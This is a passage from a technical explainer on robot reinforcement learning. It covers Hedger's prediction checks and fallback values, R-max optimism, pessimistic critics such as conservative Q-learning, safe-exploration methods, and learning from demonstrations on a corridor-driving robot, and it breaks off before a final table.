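Smart relies on exploration to get past this edge. With a small probability, the program adds random noise to the greedy action, so the robot sometimes tries a speed slightly outside the supported region. Each new example extends the region a little.

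### Hedger's training step

After each action, Hedger updates its stored examples:

1. Update the reward limits.
2. Search the possible actions in the next state for the highest prediction, using the procedure above.
3. Predict the value of the action just taken, and keep the list of neighbours and their weights.
4. Apply the Q-learning update to get a new value.
5. Store the state and action with this value as a new example.
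6. Move the neighbours' values towards the new one.

For a neighbour with value qᵢ and weight wᵢ, the last step is

qᵢ ← qᵢ + α × wᵢ × (new value − qᵢ)

Suppose the robot turns at 0.3 and gets no reward, and the best prediction in the next state is 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.81. A learning rate of 0.2 moves the estimate from 0.60 to 0.642, and the neighbours change as follows:

| Stored turning speed | Weight | Old value | New value |
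|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.700 | 0.691 |

If the learner did not update the neighbours, it would keep fitting surfaces to values from early in training, and one new example would have little effect among many old ones. In Smart's simulated car-on-the-hill experiments, updating the neighbours significantly improved the total reward, the number of steps to the goal and the success rate.

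The step assumes that nearby actions have similar values, which is wrong at the edge of an obstacle. If a stored collision has a value of −1 and a weight of 0.78, a single nearby update to 0.6 raises that value to about −0.75.

The fallback value also enters the training targets. Suppose the robot is heading for an obstacle, and the best action it has tried in the next state is worth −0.8. If another action there has no support, its fallback value of 0 becomes the maximum, and the target does not reflect the danger. With a fallback of −1, the maximum would be −0.8 and the target −0.72.

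### A local average as the fallback

Smart also tested a weighted average of the stored examples as the fallback. For the turning speed of 0.42, it gives 0.65 instead of 0, so the estimate no longer drops sharply at the edge of the data. It also removes the need to choose a constant. Gordon's guarantee means averaging alone cannot make the estimates diverge. However, an untried action that leads to a collision still gets a high value if its neighbours were successful.

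Smart's experiments do not show which fallback is better. The program trained for 500 runs on the car-on-the-hill task and was tested from 100 starting positions. Across all combinations of Hedger's optional features, averaging made no significant difference to reward, steps or success. When Smart combined averaging with the three features that had proved useful, results were generally better, but not always significantly. Smart still preferred averaging because a badly chosen constant could cause serious problems.

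### R-max and optimism

R-max is a learning algorithm that assumes the best about everything unfamiliar. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) formally justified this kind of optimism, which researchers had already used as a rule of thumb.

The program keeps a table of the reward and next state for every action in every state. At first, all the entries are unknown. The program assumes that each unknown action earns the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where every action earns that reward forever. It calculates the best plan in this partly imaginary world, and the robot follows it. Once the robot has tried an action often enough in a state, the program replaces the assumption with the observed results and plans again.

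With discounting, this assumption would give every unknown action a value of r_max/(1 − γ), which is the ceiling Hedger uses to reject predictions. (R-max itself uses average rewards without discounting.) The same value would therefore lead an R-max robot towards untried actions.

The guarantee follows from comparing the imaginary world with the real one. The imaginary world is at least as rewarding, so its best plan has a predicted reward at least as high as the true optimum. If the known entries are accurate, the robot can receive less than predicted only by reaching an unknown entry. It therefore either gets close to the best possible reward or has a reasonable chance of learning something new. If rewards are at most 1, a plan whose average reward is at least 0.1 below the optimum has at least a one in ten chance of reaching an unknown entry.

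The table is finite, so the robot can learn something new only a limited number of times. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, R-max comes close to the best achievable average reward within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

That number can still be enormous. The proof requires about

(4NTR / ε)³

tries of each action in each state, unless a second term in the formula is larger. N is the number of states, R is the largest reward, ε is the permitted error, and T is how many steps the best policy needs to get near its long-run average. For a tiny task with N = 10, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 64 billion tries. At the corridor robot's three decisions a second, one entry would take about 680 years. This is a worst-case requirement for tasks with random outcomes. If an action always had the same result, one try would be enough.

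R-max is dangerous on a physical robot because it assigns the maximum reward to actions the robot hasn't tried, including harmful ones. If a robot has never driven off the top of a staircase, R-max plans a route there to try it. In a task with random outcomes, one fall is not enough data for R-max to replace the assumed reward with an estimate.

Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results mainly relevant when the learner can get from any state to any other, which a robot that has broken itself cannot do. They also measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state. If a broken robot receives no reward, that value is zero, so the results don't guarantee any reward. The proof treats poor rewards during learning as a temporary loss that a long enough period of good behaviour can offset.

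R-max also needs a finite table of states. Jong and Stone (2007) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Continuous State Spaces* that such tables do not extend directly to continuous states.

### The lower of two critics

A common form of pessimism is to use the lower of two critics' estimates, as BCQ does. This requires no threshold, because the correction grows with the gap between the estimates.

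The lower estimate partly offsets maximisation bias. In Thrun and Schwartz's example of equally good actions, with independent errors between −1 and 1, the learner now takes the lower of two estimates for each action and then picks the action with the highest result. The average errors are:

| Number of actions | One critic | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
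| 10 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The right amount of pessimism depends on the task, because the method removes almost half of the bias with ten actions but makes an unbiased estimate too low with one.

*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how two widely used methods apply the idea. TD3 uses the lower estimate in the critics' targets but trains the actor on one critic alone. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses the lower estimate for both, so its actor also tends to avoid actions on which the critics disagree.

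### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar actions during training, so the learner does not need to check them one by one. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual squared error. In its most common form, the penalty for each state is

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) of the recorded actions ]

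Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate. The sum covers all possible actions. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the first term and raising the second.

Suppose a state has one recorded action, worth 0.5, and two unrecorded actions with estimates of 0.3 and 4. The first term is the logarithm of e⁰·⁵ + e⁰·³ + e⁴, or 4.05, so the penalty is 3.55α. The action estimated at 4 contributes 95 per cent of the sum and so receives 95 per cent of the downward pressure. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the penalty tends to lower whichever value is highest. The second term keeps the recorded action's value from falling too.

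With a large enough α, the average estimate for the learned policy's actions is, with high probability, no higher than their true average value, though individual estimates can still be too high. A version without the second term, also studied by Kumar and colleagues, gives a lower limit on the value of every action but underestimates more. In their experiments, conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, especially with data from a mixture of policies.

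The penalty is largest when the learned policy differs most from the record. Consider a one-step task where the learner knows the rewards exactly. If the recorded policy chose the best action with probability p, and the learned policy always chooses it, the basic method underestimates its value by

α × (1/p − 1)

The penalty on the best action is zero if that action is always the one in the record, α if it appears half the time, and 9α if it appears one time in ten. The method therefore penalises the best action most when the people or programs that produced the data rarely chose it.

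Tests on two simulated running robots fit this pattern. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data in different proportions and found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the random share grew. Random data are also less informative about good behaviour, so the penalty may not explain the whole decline.

### Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

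A learner can also adjust each estimate by its uncertainty. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the general formula:

adjusted value = Q(s, a) − λ × U(s, a)

U is a measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and λ (lambda) sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose the familiar action is worth 0.5 with no disagreement, and the ensemble's average for the unknown action is 0.9 with a disagreement of 0.3:

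| λ | Adjusted value of the unknown action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (optimistic) | 1.2 | Unknown |
| 0 | 0.9 | Unknown |
| 1 | 0.6 | Unknown |
| 2 | 0.3 | Familiar |

Unlike Hedger's fallback, this method keeps the original prediction and reduces it gradually. It depends on U being large where the prediction is wrong.

*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) tested this in a simulated puzzle task. The experiment took 128 recorded state-action pairs that the critics had not trained on, shifted each action towards a random one in steps of 20 per cent, and used 64 simulated runs to find the true value of each altered action. The rank correlation between the two critics' disagreement and the prediction error was 0.943, where 1 is a perfect match. This compares averages at six distances from the data, and the two rankings matched except for one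 neighbouring pair. The result shows that disagreement rises with error on average, but not that it can identify a particular bad prediction.

### The theory of pessimism with fixed data

A bad action can look good by chance in a fixed record of past trials. Suppose a robot has tried action A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and action B once, with a reward of 1, though B's true average is 0.2. If the robot picks the action with the highest recorded average, it chooses B. If it first subtracts 1/√n from each action's average, where n is the number of times it has tried that action, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0, so it chooses A.

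Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this kind of accident a *spurious correlation*. They note that the penalty for avoiding it is the exploration bonus from online learning with its sign reversed. An online learner can add 1/√n and choose B because it will learn B's true value after a few more tries, which an offline learner doesn't get.

For a single choice, the argument for pessimism is short. Suppose every estimate is within U of the true value, where U can differ between actions. Then:

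1. The chosen action's true value is at least its estimate minus its own U.
2. That adjusted estimate is at least as high as the best action's adjusted estimate, or the learner would have chosen the best action.
3. The best action's adjusted estimate is at least its true value minus 2U.

The loss from choosing the wrong action is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the *best* action. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the other actions, so it holds no matter how many poorly tested actions the record contains. If A is the best action and its U is 0.1, the learner loses at most 0.2.

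Jin and colleagues extended this argument to tasks with many steps. The loss depends on how well the record covers the states and actions along the best policy's path, so pessimism cannot make up for a record that leaves out an important part of that path. For tasks in which rewards and transitions follow a linear formula, they proved that no offline method can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

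The result requires a penalty at least as large as the actual error. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires this to hold with high probability for all states and actions at once. Disagreement between neural critics is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

Even with a worst-case guarantee, pessimism also may not be best for every record. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* notes that optimism may do better when the recorded policy rarely chose good actions, because those actions are then the uncertain ones. The objection to pessimism is stronger for a robot that can still gather data. If it always chooses the familiar action worth 0.5, it never discovers that the unknown one is worth 0.9.

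### Changing the degree of pessimism during learning

Recent methods adjust pessimism as the learner trains. Werge and colleagues combine the average of an ensemble with its disagreement:

value used = average + κ × disagreement

This κ is unrelated to Hedger's minimum weight. A negative κ makes the value estimates pessimistic, and a positive κ makes them optimistic. The program learns two values of κ, one for the critics' targets and one for training the actor. It lowers the critics' κ by a small fixed amount if most targets in a batch are higher than the current estimates, and raises it if most are lower. It adjusts the actor's κ to bring the estimates computed with that κ closer to the targets.

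On simulated robots, the critics' κ became negative, while the actor's usually stayed near zero or became positive. The learner therefore used cautious targets but still let the actor try uncertain actions. Werge and colleagues compared the method with two fixed rules, all with ten critics and 20 rounds of training per robot step. REDQ uses the lower of two randomly chosen critics in its targets and the average for its actor. The other rule always uses the lowest of all ten. These are the scores on four of the 14 tasks:

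| Simulated task | Learned κ | REDQ | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, standing | 935 | 109 | 0 |
| Humanoid, walking | 484 | 454 | 2 |
| Two-legged robot, running | 741 | 649 | 258 |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 4,744 | 4,828 | 1 |

The learned method had a higher average score than REDQ on ten tasks, although some differences were small. With only two critics and one round of training per step, it did about as well as existing methods, so most of the benefit came with large ensembles and intensive training. The update rule compares the critics' estimates with targets that also contain estimates, not with completed runs, so an error that affects both can go uncorrected.

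*UACER* (2025), which trains simulated robots against an adversary, also adjusts how much the ensemble's uncertainty counts during training. It found that limited optimism worked better than three pessimistic rules: one that reduced the penalty for uncertainty over time, one that increased it, and one that always used the lowest estimate. Adding critics to the ensemble did not always improve performance.

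Another approach is to prepare several degrees of pessimism in advance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, which first learns a model of the task from recorded data. It then trains a pool of policies, ranging from those that favour high predicted rewards to those that favour low uncertainty. Once the robot is online, a selection program chooses a policy at every step, based on the current state and the rewards each policy has earned, and the chosen policy continues to learn.

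A pool of policies is useful because the best degree of pessimism depended on the task. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the recorded one, and the most optimistic did best when the experimenters changed the physics and the rewards.

HiP3's average scores after 100,000 online steps, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert, were:

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
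|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, which learns online from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL, which starts from pessimistic offline estimates | 65.7 | 44.3 |

Keeping several policies also worked better than keeping one in all 12 tests with a changed task. The selection program kept switching between policies, and the one it used most controlled the robot for only 42 per cent of steps on average.

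HiP3 lost its advantage when the record included expert behaviour and the task stayed the same. In that setting, AWAC, an older method that fine-tunes a single policy, scored higher on all three robots. HiP3's performance still dropped at the start of online learning. In these simulations the drop only lowered the score, but on a physical robot it would mean a period of worse movements.

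## What the checks cost in learning speed

A check slows learning when it rejects a correct prediction. The robot may then miss a good action, and the update for the previous state uses a less accurate number. But accepting a wildly wrong prediction can slow learning much more, because the robot may spend many runs acting on it. The supposed trade-off is that a learner gives up some correct predictions to avoid some ruinous ones.

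Three quantities largely decide whether this is worthwhile:

- *False rejection rate* (f): the share of sound predictions that the check rejects.
- *Cost of a wild estimate* (W): measured here as the size of its error.
- *Quality of the fallback* (F): the typical error of the value that replaces a rejected prediction.

Let w be the share of predictions that are wild, and c the share of those that the check catches. If sound predictions have no error, the check reduces the average error by

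w × c × (W − F) − (1 − w) × f × F

The left-hand part is the benefit of catching wild estimates, and the right-hand part is the cost of false rejections.

Suppose one prediction in a hundred is wild. The check catches 80 per cent of the wild predictions but also rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones, and the fallback is typically off by 0.5. If a wild estimate is off by 41, like the accumulated overestimate at the start of the corridor, the check removes an average of 0.324 of error per prediction and adds only 0.025. If wild estimates are off by just 2, it removes 0.012 and still adds 0.025, so the learner would do better without it. The two amounts are equal when wild estimates are off by about 3.6.

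This formula leaves out two effects. Bootstrapping copies a wildly wrong estimate into other states, so the estimate does more harm than the formula implies. A support check also tends to make its false rejections at the edge of the data, where the robot may have to go to find something better.

### Smart's test of Hedger's features

Smart and Kaelbling presented Hedger as an algorithm that approximates values safely and learns quickly from little data. Smart later tested how much each of its features contributed, using the car-on-the-hill task, which he calls mountain-car. The reward is 1 for reaching the top of the hill, −1 for backing too far up the opposite hill and 0 otherwise.

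Smart tested 32 versions of the learner, one for each combination of five features switched on or off. Each version first learned from ten runs in which a person controlled the simulated car, all starting from rest. It then practised for 500 runs from random starting states. After every ten runs, Smart turned learning off and tested the greedy policy from 100 evenly spaced starting states. A test run ended when the car reached the top or after 200 steps.

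For each feature, Smart compared the average of the 16 versions that had it with the average of the 16 that did not. "Better" in the table means a significant improvement at the 95 per cent level, and a dash means no significant difference:

| Feature | Total reward | Steps to the top | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull test (with range check) | Better | Better | Better |
| Updating the neighbours | Better | Better | Better |
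| Automatic bandwidth | Better | – | – |
| Local average as the fallback | – | – | – |
| Updates in reverse order | – | – | – |

If no feature had any effect, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons. Here seven of the 15 comparisons were significant, although the three measures are closely related. The versions with the hull test did better on every measure, so the test did not hinder learning overall on this task.

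The single positive result for automatic bandwidth may understate its value. Smart compared it with a fixed bandwidth of 1.0, which he had found by trial and error to work well. He points out that a poorly chosen fixed bandwidth could have made the other learners perform as badly as he liked.

Reverse-order updating stores each run and, once the car receives a reward, updates the values from the last step back to the first. The reward can reach the start of the run immediately, instead of one step per run. When Smart combined it with the three features that had helped, it seemed to improve the early results but made no difference after 500 runs. Many random starting states were close to the goal, so rewards spread easily without it.

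The average over all 32 versions probably understates any benefit of a better fallback, because half of them had no hull test and so rarely needed a fallback.

The overall results were also poor. Even the versions with the hull test succeeded in no more than 50 per cent of runs on average, partly because half of those versions did not update the neighbours. The study shows which features helped, but many of the learners it compared were weak.

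### The range check was never tested alone

Smart's table has no separate row for the range check because he treated it as part of the hull test. Turning on the hull test also turned on the range check, so the improvement is the combined effect of both. Separating their effects would have required testing versions with only one of the two.

The reward limits suggest that the hull test caught most of the ordinary bad estimates. As in the corridor, the general upper limit is loose, allowing values up to 100 although no true value exceeds 1. The range check could therefore catch only estimates that were about a hundred times too large. The check may still have mattered, since one such estimate can spread to many other states, but the experiment cannot show how often this happened.

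### Checks and bolder function approximators

Smart's main argument for the checks is that they let a learner use a more aggressive function approximator. He tested this by comparing JAQL, the robot learning framework he built around Hedger, with two other learners. JAQL had all its features switched on. The other two kept its demonstrations, action search and reverse-order updates but replaced Hedger with a function approximator that needs no hull test. One used local averaging for every prediction, and the other used a CMAC, the system of overlapping grids that Sutton had used successfully.

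The table also includes three policies for comparison. The tabular learner divided each state variable and the action into 100 segments and trained on ten billion simulated steps, and Smart treats its result as the best possible.

| Method | Practice runs | Successful runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | Millions | 100% | 52.00 |
| JAQL | 500 | 95.33% ± 2.76 | 70.87 ± 5.50 |
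| Local averaging | 500 | 92.60% ± 2.54 | 78.50 ± 3.82 |
| CMAC | 5,000 | 88.40% ± 2.03 | 73.77 ± 1.73 |
| Always drive right | None | 80% | 72.07 |
| Random actions | None | 26% | 152.06 |

Failed runs count as 200 steps. The car can succeed from four in five starting states by always driving right, so learning matters mainly for the remaining fifth, where it has to reverse first.

The CMAC learned far more slowly, reaching its best level after about 3,000 runs. Its figures appear to come from an easier version of the task, with a reward of −1 at every step. Smart tried this version because the CMAC learned so slowly from the sparse reward.

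JAQL came close to its final level after about ten practice runs, and during this period it was significantly better than local averaging on all three measures. Its lead lasted until about run 350, but only at the 80 per cent confidence level, a much weaker standard. After 500 runs, the difference between the two methods was not significant.

These results support Smart's argument. Local averaging is stable without a hull test, but it cannot continue a trend in the data. Locally weighted regression can, and the feature study showed that it works better with the checks than without them. JAQL learned faster than averaging alone because it used regression where the data supported it and averaging elsewhere.

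However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. Smart replaced all of Hedger, so the averaging learner may also have lacked neighbour updating and automatic bandwidth selection. The task also has only two state variables and one action, and an ellipse around the nearest examples works much better in a task that small than with camera images.

### How many predictions Hedger rejected

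Smart also recorded how often Hedger accepted its own predictions during the test runs. When JAQL took control after the demonstrations, Hedger accepted 65 per cent. The demonstrations had all started from rest at the bottom of the valley, but the test runs started all over the state space, so many queries were far from the data. As the car explored, the share of accepted predictions rose above 95 per cent.

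JAQL's lead over local averaging was clearest in the first few runs, when Hedger was rejecting the most predictions, so a high rejection rate does not necessarily slow learning. Many of those rejections were probably correct, and Hedger replaced the rejected predictions with the same kind of local average that the other learner used for every prediction.

Hedger's hull check still rejected about 4 per cent of predictions at the end of training. Smart blames the approximate shape of the hull, which can exclude a query even when the data would support a good prediction. He does not report how many rejections were mistaken, so 4 per cent is an upper limit on the share rejected by mistake at that stage. Smart says the rejections did little harm because Hedger used local averaging instead, which is only slightly less powerful than regression.

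With a poor fallback, the same rejection rate could slow learning much more. In the formula, the slowdown from false rejections is proportional to F, so if the fallback is ten times less accurate, each false rejection slows learning ten times as much.

### The line-car task

Smart's second simulated test was the line-car task, in which a car has to reach a point on a line and stay there. The reward is dense, and Smart used no demonstrations. He compared JAQL with published results by Santamaría, Sutton and Ram for three other learners. All four learners practised for 50 runs:

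| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | −1.43 |
| Non-uniform | −2.52 ± 0.45 |
| JAQL | −3.08 ± 0.46 |
| CMAC | −3.51 ± 0.45 |
| Instance-based | −3.56 ± 0.71 |

The "non-uniform" method stored its examples more densely near the goal, which required knowing in advance where accuracy would matter. JAQL used its default settings, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap.

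JAQL reached its final level in fewer than 20 runs, and its learning curve was very similar to those of the other methods, so the checks caused no visible delay but gave no clear advantage. All the learners stopped well short of the best policy because the values are too flat near the goal, and rejecting bad predictions does not make the remaining ones more precise.

### When pessimism slows exploration

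Modern methods more often use pessimistic critics than a hull test, and pessimism can slow learning in a different way. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues named this problem *pessimistic underexploration* in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019). It affects methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor favours actions with a high value under the lower of two critics' estimates.

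The actor in SAC picks actions at random from a bell curve centred on its current best guess. If the lower estimate has a false peak, training moves the curve towards that peak and narrows it. The robot then rarely tries actions far enough away to reveal the mistake.

Optimistic Actor-Critic, the method that Ciosek and colleagues proposed, keeps the lower estimate for training but explores with a higher one:

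exploration value = average of the two critics + β × half the difference between them

Suppose both critics value a slow turn at 0.6, but one values a fast turn at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. Judged by the lower estimate, the slow turn is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. With β = 1, the exploration value of the fast turn is the mean of its two values plus their standard deviation, 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the robot tries it. The optimistic value never enters the critics' targets, so bootstrapping cannot spread it. The method also limits how far the exploring policy can move from the trained one, partly to avoid disastrous actions.

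On a simulated humanoid robot, Optimistic Actor-Critic scored 5,033 ± 147, about 10 per cent higher than SAC's 4,586 ± 117. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced the optimistic estimate with the pessimistic one, performance dropped on the humanoid, the hardest task, but changed little on the other robots. On a two-legged walking robot, the full method did no better than SAC.

Ciosek and colleagues identified another source of waste that also applies to Hedger. Random noise is equally likely to push an action in either direction, even when the robot has already explored one side. In the earlier example, Hedger had data for turning speeds from 0 to 0.4, so about half of the random changes to a greedy action of 0.4 would lead back into that range. Smart suggests using the distance from the hull to guide exploration, but his program used ordinary random noise.

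### Dropping pessimism from well-regularised critics

A critic may not need pessimism if its network design prevents extreme values. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) tested this with BRO, a version of SAC that learns from the average of its critics' estimates instead of the lower one. The critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times as many as usual. To keep it stable, BRO uses layer normalisation, a penalty on large weights and occasional full network resets.

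Nauman and colleagues evaluated BRO on 40 simulated tasks, using several hundred thousand to a million steps of experience. Restoring the pessimistic estimate was among the most damaging changes they tried. The optimistic exploration policy, which resembles the one by Ciosek and colleagues, improved performance by about 10 per cent.

Simply removing pessimism from any critic would be a mistake. On a group of difficult tasks with a four-legged "dog", Nauman and colleagues kept the rest of BRO and changed only the type of network:

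| Network | Final return | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's regularised network | 763.5 | 58 |
| Network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 |

*Spectral normalisation* is another way to limit how strongly a network responds to changes in its input. It kept the values moderate, but the critic still failed to match its targets and the dog learned very little. Preventing extreme values is therefore not enough for fast learning.

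BRO extends Smart's argument about bolder function approximators to neural networks. Its safeguards allow a much larger critic, which learns faster. On seven dog and humanoid tasks, a leading method that learns a model of its environment needed about 2.5 times as many steps to reach BRO's performance. BRO's safeguards also avoid a drawback of pessimism, which lowers the values of uncertain actions and so discourages the robot from trying them.

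*FastDSAC* (2026) found a similar benefit from layer normalisation, but only for robots with many action variables. Without it, simulated humanoids with 61 action variables needed far more experience to learn to walk, and their results on a basketball task varied widely between training runs. For robots with fewer than 30 action variables, learning stayed stable without it.

Robot researchers have not settled whether to keep pessimism. *QF3* (2026) trains a simulated 29-joint humanoid with a critic that still uses the lower of two estimates. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), the target is the average of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of the gap between them. A multiple of 0.5 gives the lower of two estimates, but the multiple is 0 for one of the paper's standard learners, which leaves the plain average.

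### Speed and failures measured together

The comparisons by Ciosek and Nauman score learners by reward and don't count how often the robot falls or hits something while learning. Pessimism can therefore look wasteful in these comparisons even if it prevents damage. A few experiments from 2026 track both failures and learning speed.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms while a person watched and took over when necessary. The robot earned 10 points for a success and lost 1 for a safety violation or for an action that led the person to intervene. Overestimated values were a practical problem on the physical arms, which often returned to bad positions even after repeated corrections.

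The GAINS critic predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. To choose an action, the program samples several candidates from the policy and scores each by the average of its lowest predicted returns. A threshold sets the share of returns included in that average.

Suppose a careful movement always returns 6, while a risky one returns 10 with a probability of 70 per cent and −1 otherwise:

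| Share of outcomes counted | Careful movement | Risky movement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 6 | 3.4 | Careful |
| Worst 70% | 6 | 5.3 | Careful |
| Worst 90% | 6 | 6.3 | Risky |
| All | 6 | 6.7 | Risky |

This kind of pessimism accounts for varying outcomes rather than missing data. An action's outcomes can vary widely even when the robot has tried it many times.

In a simulated task of pushing boxes to their targets, removing this pessimistic rule lowered the success rate by 13.4 per cent and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. The rule probably raised the success rate partly because a violation ended the attempt, so an arm that avoided violations had more chances to reach the goal and learn from it.

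Too much pessimism also slowed learning. On a simulated cube-picking task, counting only the worst 10 per cent of outcomes gave a success rate 10 per cent lower after 4,000 training steps than counting the worst 70 per cent. Counting the worst 90 per cent also slowed learning, and on the box task it was the only setting that ended with a success rate below 80 per cent. The best setting was between these extremes and differed from task to task.

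Another part of the experiment shows why counting failures is not enough to judge a method. Zhang and colleagues removed a change to the training formula that had helped the critic learn from the large success reward. Safety violations fell, mainly because the arm made less progress on the task, and the success rate dropped by 30.7 per cent.

On physical robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90 per cent success in 35 to 60 minutes. But the tests that removed the pessimistic rule were all in simulation, so the physical results do not show how much the rule contributed.

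The quality of a fallback also affects learning when the fallback is a policy instead of a value. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which hands control to a cautious policy when the learned one might exceed a limit on harm. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach small goals while avoiding hazards. SOOPER fell back on a policy trained to reach larger goals, while an alternative method braked. Both started from the same trained policy and stayed within the limit, but the braking method learned more slowly.

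The two methods also differed in other ways, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap. Even with the better fallback, the learned policy failed to master the task within 200 attempts when it started from scratch.

SOOPER used its fallback less as training went on, much as Hedger accepted more of its predictions. On a simulated pole-balancing task, Wendl and colleagues also varied how pessimistically SOOPER predicted harm. More pessimism kept the robot within the limit more consistently but lowered performance somewhat.

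They tested the amount of exploration separately by varying the bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They measured *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. A medium bonus lost the least reward, because the robot explored too little with a small bonus and too much with a large one. The size of the bonus mattered less as training continued.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a physical remote-controlled car, which made 60 control decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout learning. They did not train an unrestricted learner on the car, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the limit slowed learning.

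*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) directly compares learners with and without a safety check, though only on simulated maps. The learner chooses between *options*, short programs of several actions, and a critic estimates the probability that each option will break a safety rule. Over ten training runs on a large map, the method had 87 per cent fewer violations than the same kind of learner without this protection, and 83 per cent fewer than a version that included safety as a penalty in training. It still learned an optimal policy quickly.

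In that test, the safety critic also learned during training. Violations were close to zero when the critic had been trained beforehand, so most of the remaining violations probably happened before it could recognise dangerous options.

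## Starting from demonstrations and handing control to the robot

A physical robot that acts at random can run out of battery before it finds its first reward. Most robot learners therefore start from demonstrations or a pretrained policy. The learned policy must eventually take over, and it soon encounters situations the demonstrations did not cover.

### How long random driving takes

Smart measured random driving in a simulation of the obstacle course with the obstacles removed. The robot moved forward at a constant speed and chose its turning speed at random. It started one, two or three metres from the goal, pointing straight at it, and had a simulated week to come within 20 centimetres:

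| Starting distance | Runs that reached the goal | Average time of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 46.2% | 2.0 hours |
| 2 metres | 25.0% | 6.2 hours |
| 3 metres | 18.7% | 6.5 hours |

At the robot's speed of 0.1 metres per second, driving straight to the goal from one metre away would have taken eight seconds. Two of the averages exceed the robot's battery life of about six hours, even though they leave out runs that never reached the goal. In open space, nothing turns a robot back once it drifts past the goal.

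A corridor is easier because the walls keep the robot in. Smart and Kaelbling simulated random driving in a 10-metre corridor with several limits on the turning speed. Even with the best limit, the simulated robot took slightly over two hours to find its first reward. The physical robot, which started from examples, finished all its training in about two hours. Smart and Kaelbling acknowledge that choosing actions in a better-informed way could beat random driving, but this would need knowledge of the task that a standard learner does not have.

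### Two phases of learning

Smart's framework, JAQL, divides learning into two phases. In the first, a simple program or a person with a joystick drives the robot. The learner records each state, action and reward and uses them to update Hedger's value estimates, but it has no control over the robot. In the second, the learner chooses the actions and keeps updating the estimates.

Q-learning is off-policy, so in the first phase the robot learns from the driver's actions without imitating them. If the driver swerves towards a wall and then steers back, the learner can discover that steering back leads to the reward sooner. Smart writes that the driver can be "arbitrarily bad" and still be useful. The driver's job is to keep the robot safe and take it to places where there are rewards or penalties.

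The programmer decides in advance when to switch phases. Ideally the switch would come when the value estimates are good enough, but Smart had no way to test this. The usual test, comparing predictions with data held back from training, does not work because the true Q-values are unknown. Comparing the learner's actions with the driver's does not help either, because the driver may be wrong.

If the driver is a program, it can keep running after the handover. When Hedger rejects its own predictions, the robot can take the program's action, which should be safe even though it may not be the best one. The robot then has a fallback action as well as a fallback value. SOOPER later did something similar by handing control to a cautious policy.

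Smart also describes "show-and-tell" learning, in which a person takes the robot to important places before training and assigns each one a reward by hand. The robot can then learn that a place is bad without having an accident there. Later updates may overwrite these values, so Smart advises adding the same penalties to the reward formula.

### Learning to drive down a corridor

Smart tested the two phases on a B21r, a wheeled research robot with a laser rangefinder. Its first task was to drive to the end of a corridor. A fixed rule set the robot's speed, which was up to 0.4 metres per second in the middle of the corridor and slower near the walls, so the quickest route stayed close to the centre line.

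The examples came from a program that took a few minutes to write. It turned the robot towards a point on the centre line, at a speed proportional to the angle to that point. Smart varied the strength of this response at random from run to run, which let the learner compare different turns from similar positions. With a fixed strength, the same angle would always have produced the same turn.

After every five training runs, Smart switched learning off and tested the current policy by letting it drive the robot from five fixed starting positions. He ran these tests in both phases, so the learned policy had already driven the robot before the handover. After five examples, the policy reached the end in fewer steps on average than the best example. After 30, the improvement over every example was statistically significant.

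Smart then handed control to the learner. After another 25 training runs, its average did not differ significantly from the best a person could do steering carefully with a joystick. After 35, it was very close to the person's average, and 40 further runs changed little.

In a second experiment, a person supplied the examples with a joystick in a longer corridor. The numbers of steps in the two corridors were:

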